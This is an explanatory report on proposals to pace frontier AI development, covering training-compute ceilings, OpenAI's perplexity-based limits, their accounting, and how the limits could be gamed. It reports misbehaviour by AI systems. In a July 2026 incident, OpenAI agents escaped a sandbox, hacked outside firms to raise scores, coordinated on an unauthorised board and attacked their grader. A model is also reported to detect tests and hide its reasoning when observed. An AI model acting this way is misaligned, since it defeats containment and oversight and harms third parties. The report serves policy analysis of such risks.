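# Limits on computing power and on AI use in frontier AI development: what they would restrict and how they would be checked

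## What goes into a frontier model, and why people want to limit it

A frontier model is an AI system that is among the most capable at a given time. The frontier models discussed here are large language models, which are networks of numerical weights that predict text and that, after further training, can write software, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train such models in the United States, and several Chinese companies are some months behind. During 2026 many people inside the American companies came to argue that development should go more slowly than money and chips would allow. Most proposals for slowing it would limit either the computing power spent on new models or the use of existing AI to build them.

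### Inputs and stages

Five things go into a frontier model. Chips do the arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and the total for a model is its training compute. Data includes the text, code and images the model learns from, plus practice tasks that a program can score. Researchers decide what to try. Methods include the design of the network, the training procedure and the software that runs thousands of chips at once. The newest input is AI labour, the work done by AI agents. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that publishes on careers and AI risk, OpenAI estimates that its agents work about three days for every day its human researchers work. That ratio measures time spent, so it does not show how much faster the research goes.

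Developers can partly substitute one of these inputs for another. In 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's capability to its training compute, data and architecture. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites them as an example of openness that the industry has since given up. Each further step in capability requires multiplying the computing power, not adding a fixed amount. Better methods reduce the computing power needed by raising algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from a given number of FLOP. A limit on one input therefore gives developers a reason to work harder on the others.

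Making a model takes four stages, and each uses chips differently.

Researchers first run experiments, training many small models to compare data mixtures, network designs and training settings before they commit to an expensive run. No single experiment is large, but together they can use more computing power than the final run.

In pretraining, a model processes trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) and adjusts its weights to predict the next one. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six FLOP per weight per token. A hypothetical model that uses 500 billion weights on each of 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size is hard to hide because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

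The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of the computing power at this stage goes to producing the attempts, which is the same operation as running a finished model and takes roughly two FLOP per weight per token. Samuel Hammond, a policy economist whom the newsletter writer Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, attributes most of the recent gains to more reinforcement learning on older chip clusters. If he is right, a rule that counted only pretraining would miss much of the training that now improves models.

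The last stage is deployment, where the company runs the model to produce answers or actions, a process called inference. Inference is external when it serves customers and internal when it serves the developer, and internal inference is the source of AI labour. The same chips can do either kind, and can go back to training the next day.

### Why chips

Chips are the easiest of the five inputs for an outsider to control. Anyone who obtains a dataset can copy it, and methods spread through papers, through staff who change employers and, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, through San Francisco house parties. But a chip is a physical object with a manufacturer, a buyer and a location. Frontier developers need very large numbers of chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and sit in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Only a few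 firms supply them. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the market, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* identifies this narrow supply chain as a significant source of leverage, because research, training and inference all depend on it. The essay is still fairly pessimistic about restraint in practice, especially between countries. There are also technical reasons for caution. A count of chips does not reveal what they are computing, and 80,000 Hours compares a ceiling on computing power to a limit on a car's fuel, which restrains the car less as the engine improves.

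### The loop in which AI builds AI

Suppose a developer trains a model that writes good software. The developer then uses it to work on the next model by running experiments, writing practice tasks, building tests, and speeding up the code that runs on the chips. The next model arrives sooner, or turns out better, and takes over more of the same work. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when no human takes part.

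Hammond thinks a weak form of the loop already exists in the partial automation of programming, and he worries about what will happen when the loop closes. So far, slow human work has left a gap between one model and the next. Researchers have used that gap to probe new abilities and design better tests, while everyone else repaired their software. A closed loop would remove the gap. Hammond expects leaps that took three to six months to come at least daily, and he reports that a straight line through past release dates gives a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. That projection uses only release dates, and Hammond himself doubts that a daily release would make sense. Sceptics reply that automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and that adding a thousand of them would not make a long training run finish sooner. Nobody has observed a closed loop,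 so people still disagree about how much it would speed up progress.

The case for limits requires only that capability grow faster than people's ability to test, monitor and secure the models, and there is some evidence of that already. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, recognised tests as tests about half of the time. They also found that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model may behave differently elsewhere. The limits are meant to slow capability growth enough that people can solve such problems before the next model makes them worse.

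In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan break the argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research and development, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow progress towards it is a good way to address those risks. Both work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank generally friendly to faster technology. They consider the claims serious enough to justify preparation but too uncertain to justify a slowdown yet. Many opponents accept the first two claims but reject the third, for instance because they think rivals would not comply.

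### Four aims that people confuse

Pacing means making capability grow more slowly than it otherwise would, without stopping it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave roughly this definition in September, as AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports. He said the costs of safety work would slow progress, but it would stay rapid. People who use the word disagree about which rate progress should be slower than. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wants to temporarily hold back a future acceleration, keeping progress slower than it would otherwise become but still well above today's rate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to slow down from their current rate.

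A temporary pause stops the growth of frontier capability for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a pause of a couple of years. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by a former OpenAI researcher. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a mandatory pause as the simplest of four options, so the labels "pause" and "pacing" overlap in practice. Some advocates would not wait for an agreement. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that the danger is already great enough for a single laboratory to stop on its own, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow.

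In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the point about authoritarian states counts only against a pause that China does not join. He would like Amodei to say whether a pause that bound everyone would be desirable. That is a fair request, because the answer would show whether they disagree about enforcing a pause or about how dangerous AI development is.

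Few people defend a permanent ban. The best-known call for prohibition, a public statement of October 2025, concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in every area. Its signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

In a delayed release, a company finishes a model and then holds it back from the public, usually for more testing. As ChinaTalk points out, this is not pacing, because it does not slow the growth of capabilities. The developer can still use the model from the first day to help build the next one, whereas a waiting period would bar it from that work for a fixed time. Delay protects the public from the model's misuse and gives defenders time to fix their software, but it does not address the risk of an accident inside the laboratory.

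None of the four requires anyone to switch off models already in use. Companies could stop building more powerful systems and keep selling the current ones.

### How the idea reached the centre of the debate

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful models. Elon Musk signed it, but no laboratory paused. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On this view, a slowdown is worthwhile only once models are capable enough for researchers to learn about the danger by studying them, and models had reached that point by 2026.

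An accident in July 2026 changed the mood. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a suite of exercises in exploiting software flaws. The agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and reached the open internet. They then broke into at least two outside companies to try to raise their scores, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported after OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. The companies included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, and the cloud company Modal Labs. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, some 95 percent of them running an unreleased research model. Hundreds took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried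 to compromise the system that was grading them.

The attack exposed a failure of monitoring, though it did not involve AI building better AI. By Zvi's account, OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater skill could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's judgement, but the oversight failure behind it is documented, and Anthropic has reported milder incidents. Altman, who had long favoured speed, conceded that developers "may have to pace" their work, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

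On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of coordinating a slowdown do not yet exist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

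The copy with 1,171 names includes Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; by August the total had passed 1,300. The signatories are still a small part of the workforce. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a tally by the researcher Andrew Trask, who used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. The letter is good evidence of what many senior researchers fear, but not of what the average employee thinks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, found the wording too soft. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the statement as a call for a "pause button" and went further than the signatories by demanding that the companies pause at once.

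In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the state politicians who led the writing of three laws on frontier AI also urged the laboratories to work together, and said that coordinated pacing was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Eight days later, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave the debate its usual vocabulary. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind because of the speed at which AI had begun to help build AI, and because of the Hugging Face attack. He proposed three steps.

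- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives independent assessors continuing access, close to that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
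- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei would use the time for alignment (making models reliably pursue what their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them), testing, and more careful operations. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk backed the call the same day. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be setting the rules for everyone else.

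The September essay contained no number that a regulator could enforce. More specific ideas followed in November. Amodei's second essay set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave neither a starting value nor a date. The Institute for Progress had suggested that if automated research passes a risk threshold, government should encourage companies to move chips and staff to safety work or to new applications of existing models.

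### The main types of limit

| Type of limit | What it acts on | Who proposes or describes it | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on a training run | FLOP spent on a single model | 80,000 Hours describes a ceiling that rises slowly | Better methods; use of existing models |
| Limit on measured prediction | Perplexity, with other measurements | Pachocki, as reported by Business Standard | Work on models that stay short of the limit |
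| Rule on compute allocation | Division of a company's chips among uses | AI Futures Project, including a version with all chips on inference; Institute for Progress, once a risk threshold is passed | Service to customers; in some versions, safety research |
| Limit on AI R&D automation | Use of AI to build more capable AI | Amodei, as a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement | Research that people direct; customers' use of AI |
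| Safety checkpoint | Further development of a model with a dangerous capability | 80,000 Hours describes it as one of the less heavy-handed rules | All work below the danger line, and above it once the company has proved control |
| Delayed release | Public access to a finished model | ChinaTalk describes it as the direction of US regulation | Training and internal use |

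## Ceilings on a single training run, set in operations or in pretraining loss

The simplest way to limit frontier AI is to cap the size of any single training run. Developers could choose their own data, methods and customers, as long as training each model took fewer than an agreed number of FLOP. Better methods get more out of the same computation, though, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models over time. A limit on perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November 2026, would account for improving methods, but it brings other problems.

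### How to count a run

Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, uses two of these because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error, uses the other four. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

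N here means active weights, the ones used to process a given token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which are divided into blocks and use only a few of them for each token. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion weights but only 80 billion active ones, so each token takes about a thirty-fifth of the computation that the total number of weights suggests.

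Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips are idle for much of a run until data or results from other chips arrive, so 40 percent utilisation is a reasonable figure for a large run. If the developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second at that utilisation and finishes in 1.8 million seconds, or about 21 days.

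An outsider rarely knows N or D and has to estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, running time and utilisation. Exame reports that Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in 38 days. Each chip can do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice that in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The run would have used 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20 percent utilisation in 16-bit, or slightly more than 10²⁶ at 40 percent in 8-bit. Anyone enforcing a ceiling between those figures would need the company's own records.

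### What belongs in the total

Pretraining compute is easier to count than the compute used in later training. Suppose the hypothetical model then goes through reinforcement learning, where it generates 10 trillion tokens while attempting practice tasks. Generating them takes two FLOP per active weight per token, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on all of them takes six, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This raises the total from 7.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would exceed a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP if the rule counted all of this compute, but not if it counted only pretraining.

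Existing laws differ on which computing counts toward the total. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, counts the original run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The preamble of the EU's AI Act covers all activities meant to raise a model's capabilities before deployment. It explicitly includes generating synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, which California's definition does not mention.

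The choice of rule matters a great deal for distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. If a smaller model with 40 billion active weights learns from 10 trillion tokens that the large model wrote, its own training takes only 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including the computation the large model used to write the tokens raises the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and including the large model's pretraining as well raises it to 8.2 × 10²⁵, about 34 times the figure for the smaller model's training alone. A developer would prefer the lowest figure. But a rule that always counted the older model's training toward the new model's total would be hard to apply, because AI models now write a good deal of the text on the internet and almost every new model has learned something from an older one. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 used a cost threshold, treating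 a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million.

Whether a failed run should count toward the ceiling depends on the ceiling's purpose. If the aim is to identify dangerous models, an abandoned run need not count, since nobody will use its weights, but if the aim is to slow research, it should count, because the developer learned from it. California's definition applies to a finished model and its predecessors, so an abandoned run adds nothing to the total for the model that replaces it. A rule that counted every experiment would in effect limit a developer's whole research budget.

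### Thresholds in law and ceilings on paper

The compute figures in the best-known laws are thresholds that trigger duties, and a company that meets those duties may train as large a model as it can afford. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, which its provider must assess and reduce. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, above which a developer must meet transparency and incident-reporting requirements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

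*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a true ceiling. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Some models that anyone can already download were trained with more compute than the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The 100,000 chips in the example above would reach the ceiling in seven hours.

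They set the ceiling so low mainly because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they regard a ceiling that is too high as far more harmful than one that is too low. They also expect methods to improve between the drafting of the treaty and its entry into force, so that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a better model than it does today. Governments could change the figures during negotiation or afterwards. The ceiling is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. This aim is much more drastic than pacing, and someone who wants only an extra year or two would have no reason to choose 10²⁴ FLOP.

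Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggested a far higher ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP for training in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, together with a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. He wants to keep companies from building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and he chose computing power because outsiders can measure it. The speed limit, which equals the full output of 100,000 of the example's chips, is meant to restrict how fast a system can run and how many copies of it can work together.

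Aguirre's training ceiling applied to the next generation of models, not to existing ones. In October 2025 Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited an estimate by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. Such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which Josh You considered irresponsible for a company that also had to serve customers and run experiments.

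| FLOP | Where the figure comes from | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft treaty | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | Prohibition |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Duties to assess and reduce risk |
| 10²⁶ | California's law; US order of 2023, now revoked | Duties of transparency or reporting |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's essay | Prohibition |

### What better methods do to a ceiling

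If algorithmic efficiency rises g-fold each year, then after t years a run at a fixed ceiling provides gᵗ times as much effective training as it did at the start. After two years, that is 9 times as much if g = 3 and 36 times as much if g = 6.

The value of g therefore matters most in designing a FLOP ceiling, and researchers do not know it well. Epoch AI's standard estimate, published in 2024, is that the computing power needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Later work at Epoch used benchmark scores instead of prediction error and put g nearer six, again with wide uncertainty.

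Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), give a reason to think that a ceiling would itself lower g. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the previous decade and could account for only a small part of the efficiency gains that others had estimated. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If that pattern holds, developers barred from training large models will gain less from new methods than the historical figures suggest. The finding covers methods only up to 2023, though, and is weak evidence about what automated research might discover.

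The differences between companies are large too. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that MAI-Base-2 is 4 to 12 times as efficient in pretraining as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told his staff on 15 October that Microsoft now had a stronger pretrained model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the computing power. These are a company's statements about its own product. If they are even roughly right, a single FLOP ceiling would hold back one developer while another trained an equally capable model well below it.

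Regulators could respond by lowering the ceiling as methods improve. To keep effective training constant at g = 3, they would have to lower a ceiling of 10²⁶ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. They would have to guess g in advance, and if they assumed 3 when it was actually 6, effective training would still quadruple in two years. The ceiling would also become harder to enforce as it fell, because smaller runs need fewer chips and are affordable to more organisations.

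If the ceiling rises slowly, as 80,000 Hours describes, its yearly growth is multiplied by g. A ceiling that doubles every year, with g at 3, lets effective training grow sixfold a year. That can still be a slowdown, because Epoch has estimated that the computing power behind frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, which together with better methods meant growth of roughly twelve- to fifteenfold. A ceiling removes or reduces the growth that comes from more chips but doesn't limit the growth that comes from better methods.

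Scher and colleagues accept this, so their treaty would also prohibit research into algorithms that advance towards superintelligence, with interviews and whistleblower protection among the means of checking. Such a ban is much harder to define and enforce than a limit on chips. But without it, a treaty intended to last for decades might work for only a few years. At g = 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a little under four years, and at g = 6 in under two and a half.

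### Gains outside the counted run

Some of the largest recent gains came without bigger pretraining runs. Each new GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the computing power of the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch estimates, Transformer reports, that it used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Its developers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance, chiefly reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length before answering. A ceiling set at GPT-4.5's pretraining compute would therefore have allowed GPT-5.

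Counting reinforcement learning towards the total closes much of this gap, but it does not cover inference. A model can solve problems in an hour that it cannot solve in a minute, and the extra computation is used to answer the problem, so it does not count towards the training total. Aguirre's limit on FLOP per second is one of the few proposals that address this, although it limits how fast a model may run and not how long.

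Developers could also split a run. A company might train a model to just under the ceiling, save the weights, and start a "new" run from them the following week. Or it might train several specialised models separately and merge them. The remedy is to keep a running total for each set of weights that includes all the computing power used to train its ancestors, and to give a merged model the sum of its components' totals. California's definition already works this way for changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. This method depends on honest records of where weights came from. It also leaves the difficulty with distillation, because a student model acquires its teacher's abilities through text and shares none of its weights.

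Each fix makes a FLOP ceiling more complicated, and simplicity was much of its appeal. Its remaining advantage is that a developer can calculate a run's size before it starts, and an outsider can estimate that size from the chips and electricity the run uses, without seeing the model.

### Limiting how well a model predicts

Pachocki's proposal would limit the loss a model reaches in pretraining instead of the number of operations used to train it. He set it out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) dates that paper to 22 November. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. A further limit would follow, with its own milestone.

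To measure perplexity, a tester has the model predict a text that was not in its training data, one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records p, the probability of the token that comes next in the text. Log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p over the text. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity.

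HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) explains that a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. GPT-4 had about 100,000 tokens to choose from. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that picking one of them blindly takes about 16 bits of information, or about 11 bits for a model that knows only how common each token is. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary, its recent models need little more than one bit per token on the company's test.

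That test is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more regular than ordinary prose, so the scores would differ on a novel or a newspaper. The table gives the values in Pachocki's text, and the third column, the geometric mean of p, is calculated from them.

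| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that OpenAI tried on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
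| Expected next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The differences are numerically small because they are averages over many tokens, most of which any competent model can guess. The improvement comes mainly from the hard tokens, where a model needs to follow what the program is doing to predict its next line.

### Why a loss limit captures better methods

Google's 2022 scaling laws describe pretraining loss as a floor plus a part that shrinks as training grows. A simplified form is L = E + A / (e × C)ᵃ, where E is the randomness in the text that no model can predict, C is the number of FLOP, e is the efficiency of the methods, and A and a are constants fitted to experiments. A FLOP ceiling caps C but lets e rise, while a limit on L caps e × C. Under a limit on L, if a developer finds a method three times as efficient, the permitted C falls to a third, and regulators don't need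 to estimate g.

Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 shows how the two kinds of ceiling differ. Microsoft reported that the model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, close to that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics. If Suleyman's claim about computing power is right, a ceiling at half the operations OpenAI used would have blocked OpenAI's training run but allowed Microsoft to train a model about as good. A ceiling on loss would have treated the two models nearly alike.

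Pachocki thinks the efficiency of pretraining may soon jump. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, with modest results. When it switched to the model at about 0.76, that model solved one problem after another. Pachocki thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining research is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve as quickly. He is reasoning by analogy, and admits that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, but the company attributes most of that to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. If efficiency does jump, any schedule of FLOP ceilings based on past values of g would be far too loose.

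Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible pacing regimes. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes her and a colleague who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities but has not named a concrete metric.

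A limit on pretraining loss also has a practical advantage. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. But they can measure its loss throughout pretraining and stop the run as it nears the limit.

### Comparing scores between companies

Loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company's software divides the file into 250 tokens and another's divides it into 200 longer ones, their models score 0.80 and 1.00 per token, respectively. Researchers often avoid this discrepancy by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead. The scores still depend on what the models have learned, so a model trained heavily on code will do better on a test made of code than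 an equally capable one trained on prose.

The problem may already affect OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company did not correct for a change in token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, scores after the change would look misleadingly bad, and some of the apparent stagnation that followed would not be real. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way the scores were measured produced the shape of the whole curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

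InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, points out that nobody outside OpenAI can currently check the figures, because they come from the company's private code. Suleyman supports the initiative but warns that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS. This seems the easiest objection to meet, because an independent body could assemble a secret test set of mixed text and code and score every developer's model on it per byte.

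### Gaming the measure

Research teams have tried for years to lower pretraining loss, and Pachocki cites this as a reason to trust it as a measure. A limit based on pretraining loss would reverse the incentive, because a company near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is.

The AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2 December 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter "Z". The model gives the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite too. Any auditor would notice that. Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtler steps, such as odd changes to how text is split into tokens, or training data that damages prediction in a way that is hard to undo. They also point out that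 a company might replace next-token prediction with another training objective, perhaps for good reasons, which would make it unclear what counts as gaming.

Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and try to recover hidden ability with a short additional round of training. This requires much deeper access to a company's most valuable secrets than counting its chips does. They nonetheless think perplexity is harder to game than a requirement to write an acceptable safety case, because it at least provides a number that can be disputed.

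### What the measure leaves out

Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. As Mowshowitz reads the published series, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining although almost three years separate them, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and from training done after pretraining. A loss limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have prevented very little of that progress. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and a limit adopted now would restrict development more than one adopted in 2023.

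Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could most likely build still smarter ones under the same perplexity limit. The limit would then fail to prevent the development its supporters fear most. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a durable slowdown would eventually have to include other limits.

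No one knows in advance what a model with a given score will be able to do, either. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and he does not claim to know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS also point out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. The first limit would therefore be a guess, much as MIRI's 10²⁴ is.

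The unknown floor makes the guess harder. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor E is 0.60 and the exponent a is 0.15, close to the value that Google's 2022 results imply. Lowering the loss from 0.80 to 0.76 then takes about four times as much effective training, while an equal drop from 0.70 to 0.66 takes about thirty times as much. Near the floor, small differences in loss would correspond to large differences between models, and measurement errors would matter more.

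### The build-up of unused progress

A limit on loss, like a ceiling on FLOP, lets researchers keep improving their methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning that the company knows how to train a much better model but is not yet allowed to. If the limit is lifted or the company breaks it, capability could jump back to near its old trend. In the meantime, someone could steal the methods or leak them to a developer outside the agreement.

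They do not think this is decisive, since almost every way of slowing AI has some version of the problem. For example, a company that moves chips away from research can move them back. An overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained now. The overhang may also never be released, if the limits last or governments loosen them gradually. They would like Pachocki's limit to be combined with one on progress in pretraining methods, for which they have published a draft.

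Larsen and colleagues assess a simple version in which no company trains a model with lower perplexity than today's models for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing. They support it even as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a first standard could be amended later to cover more than pretraining. Companies might adopt a perplexity limit and treat the matter as settled, but Larsen and colleagues think the value of having any real standard probably outweighs that risk, which is more a political judgement than a technical one.

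### OpenAI's "evolving limits"

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea as company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits" on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue that something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

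They name perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but they do not give a number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

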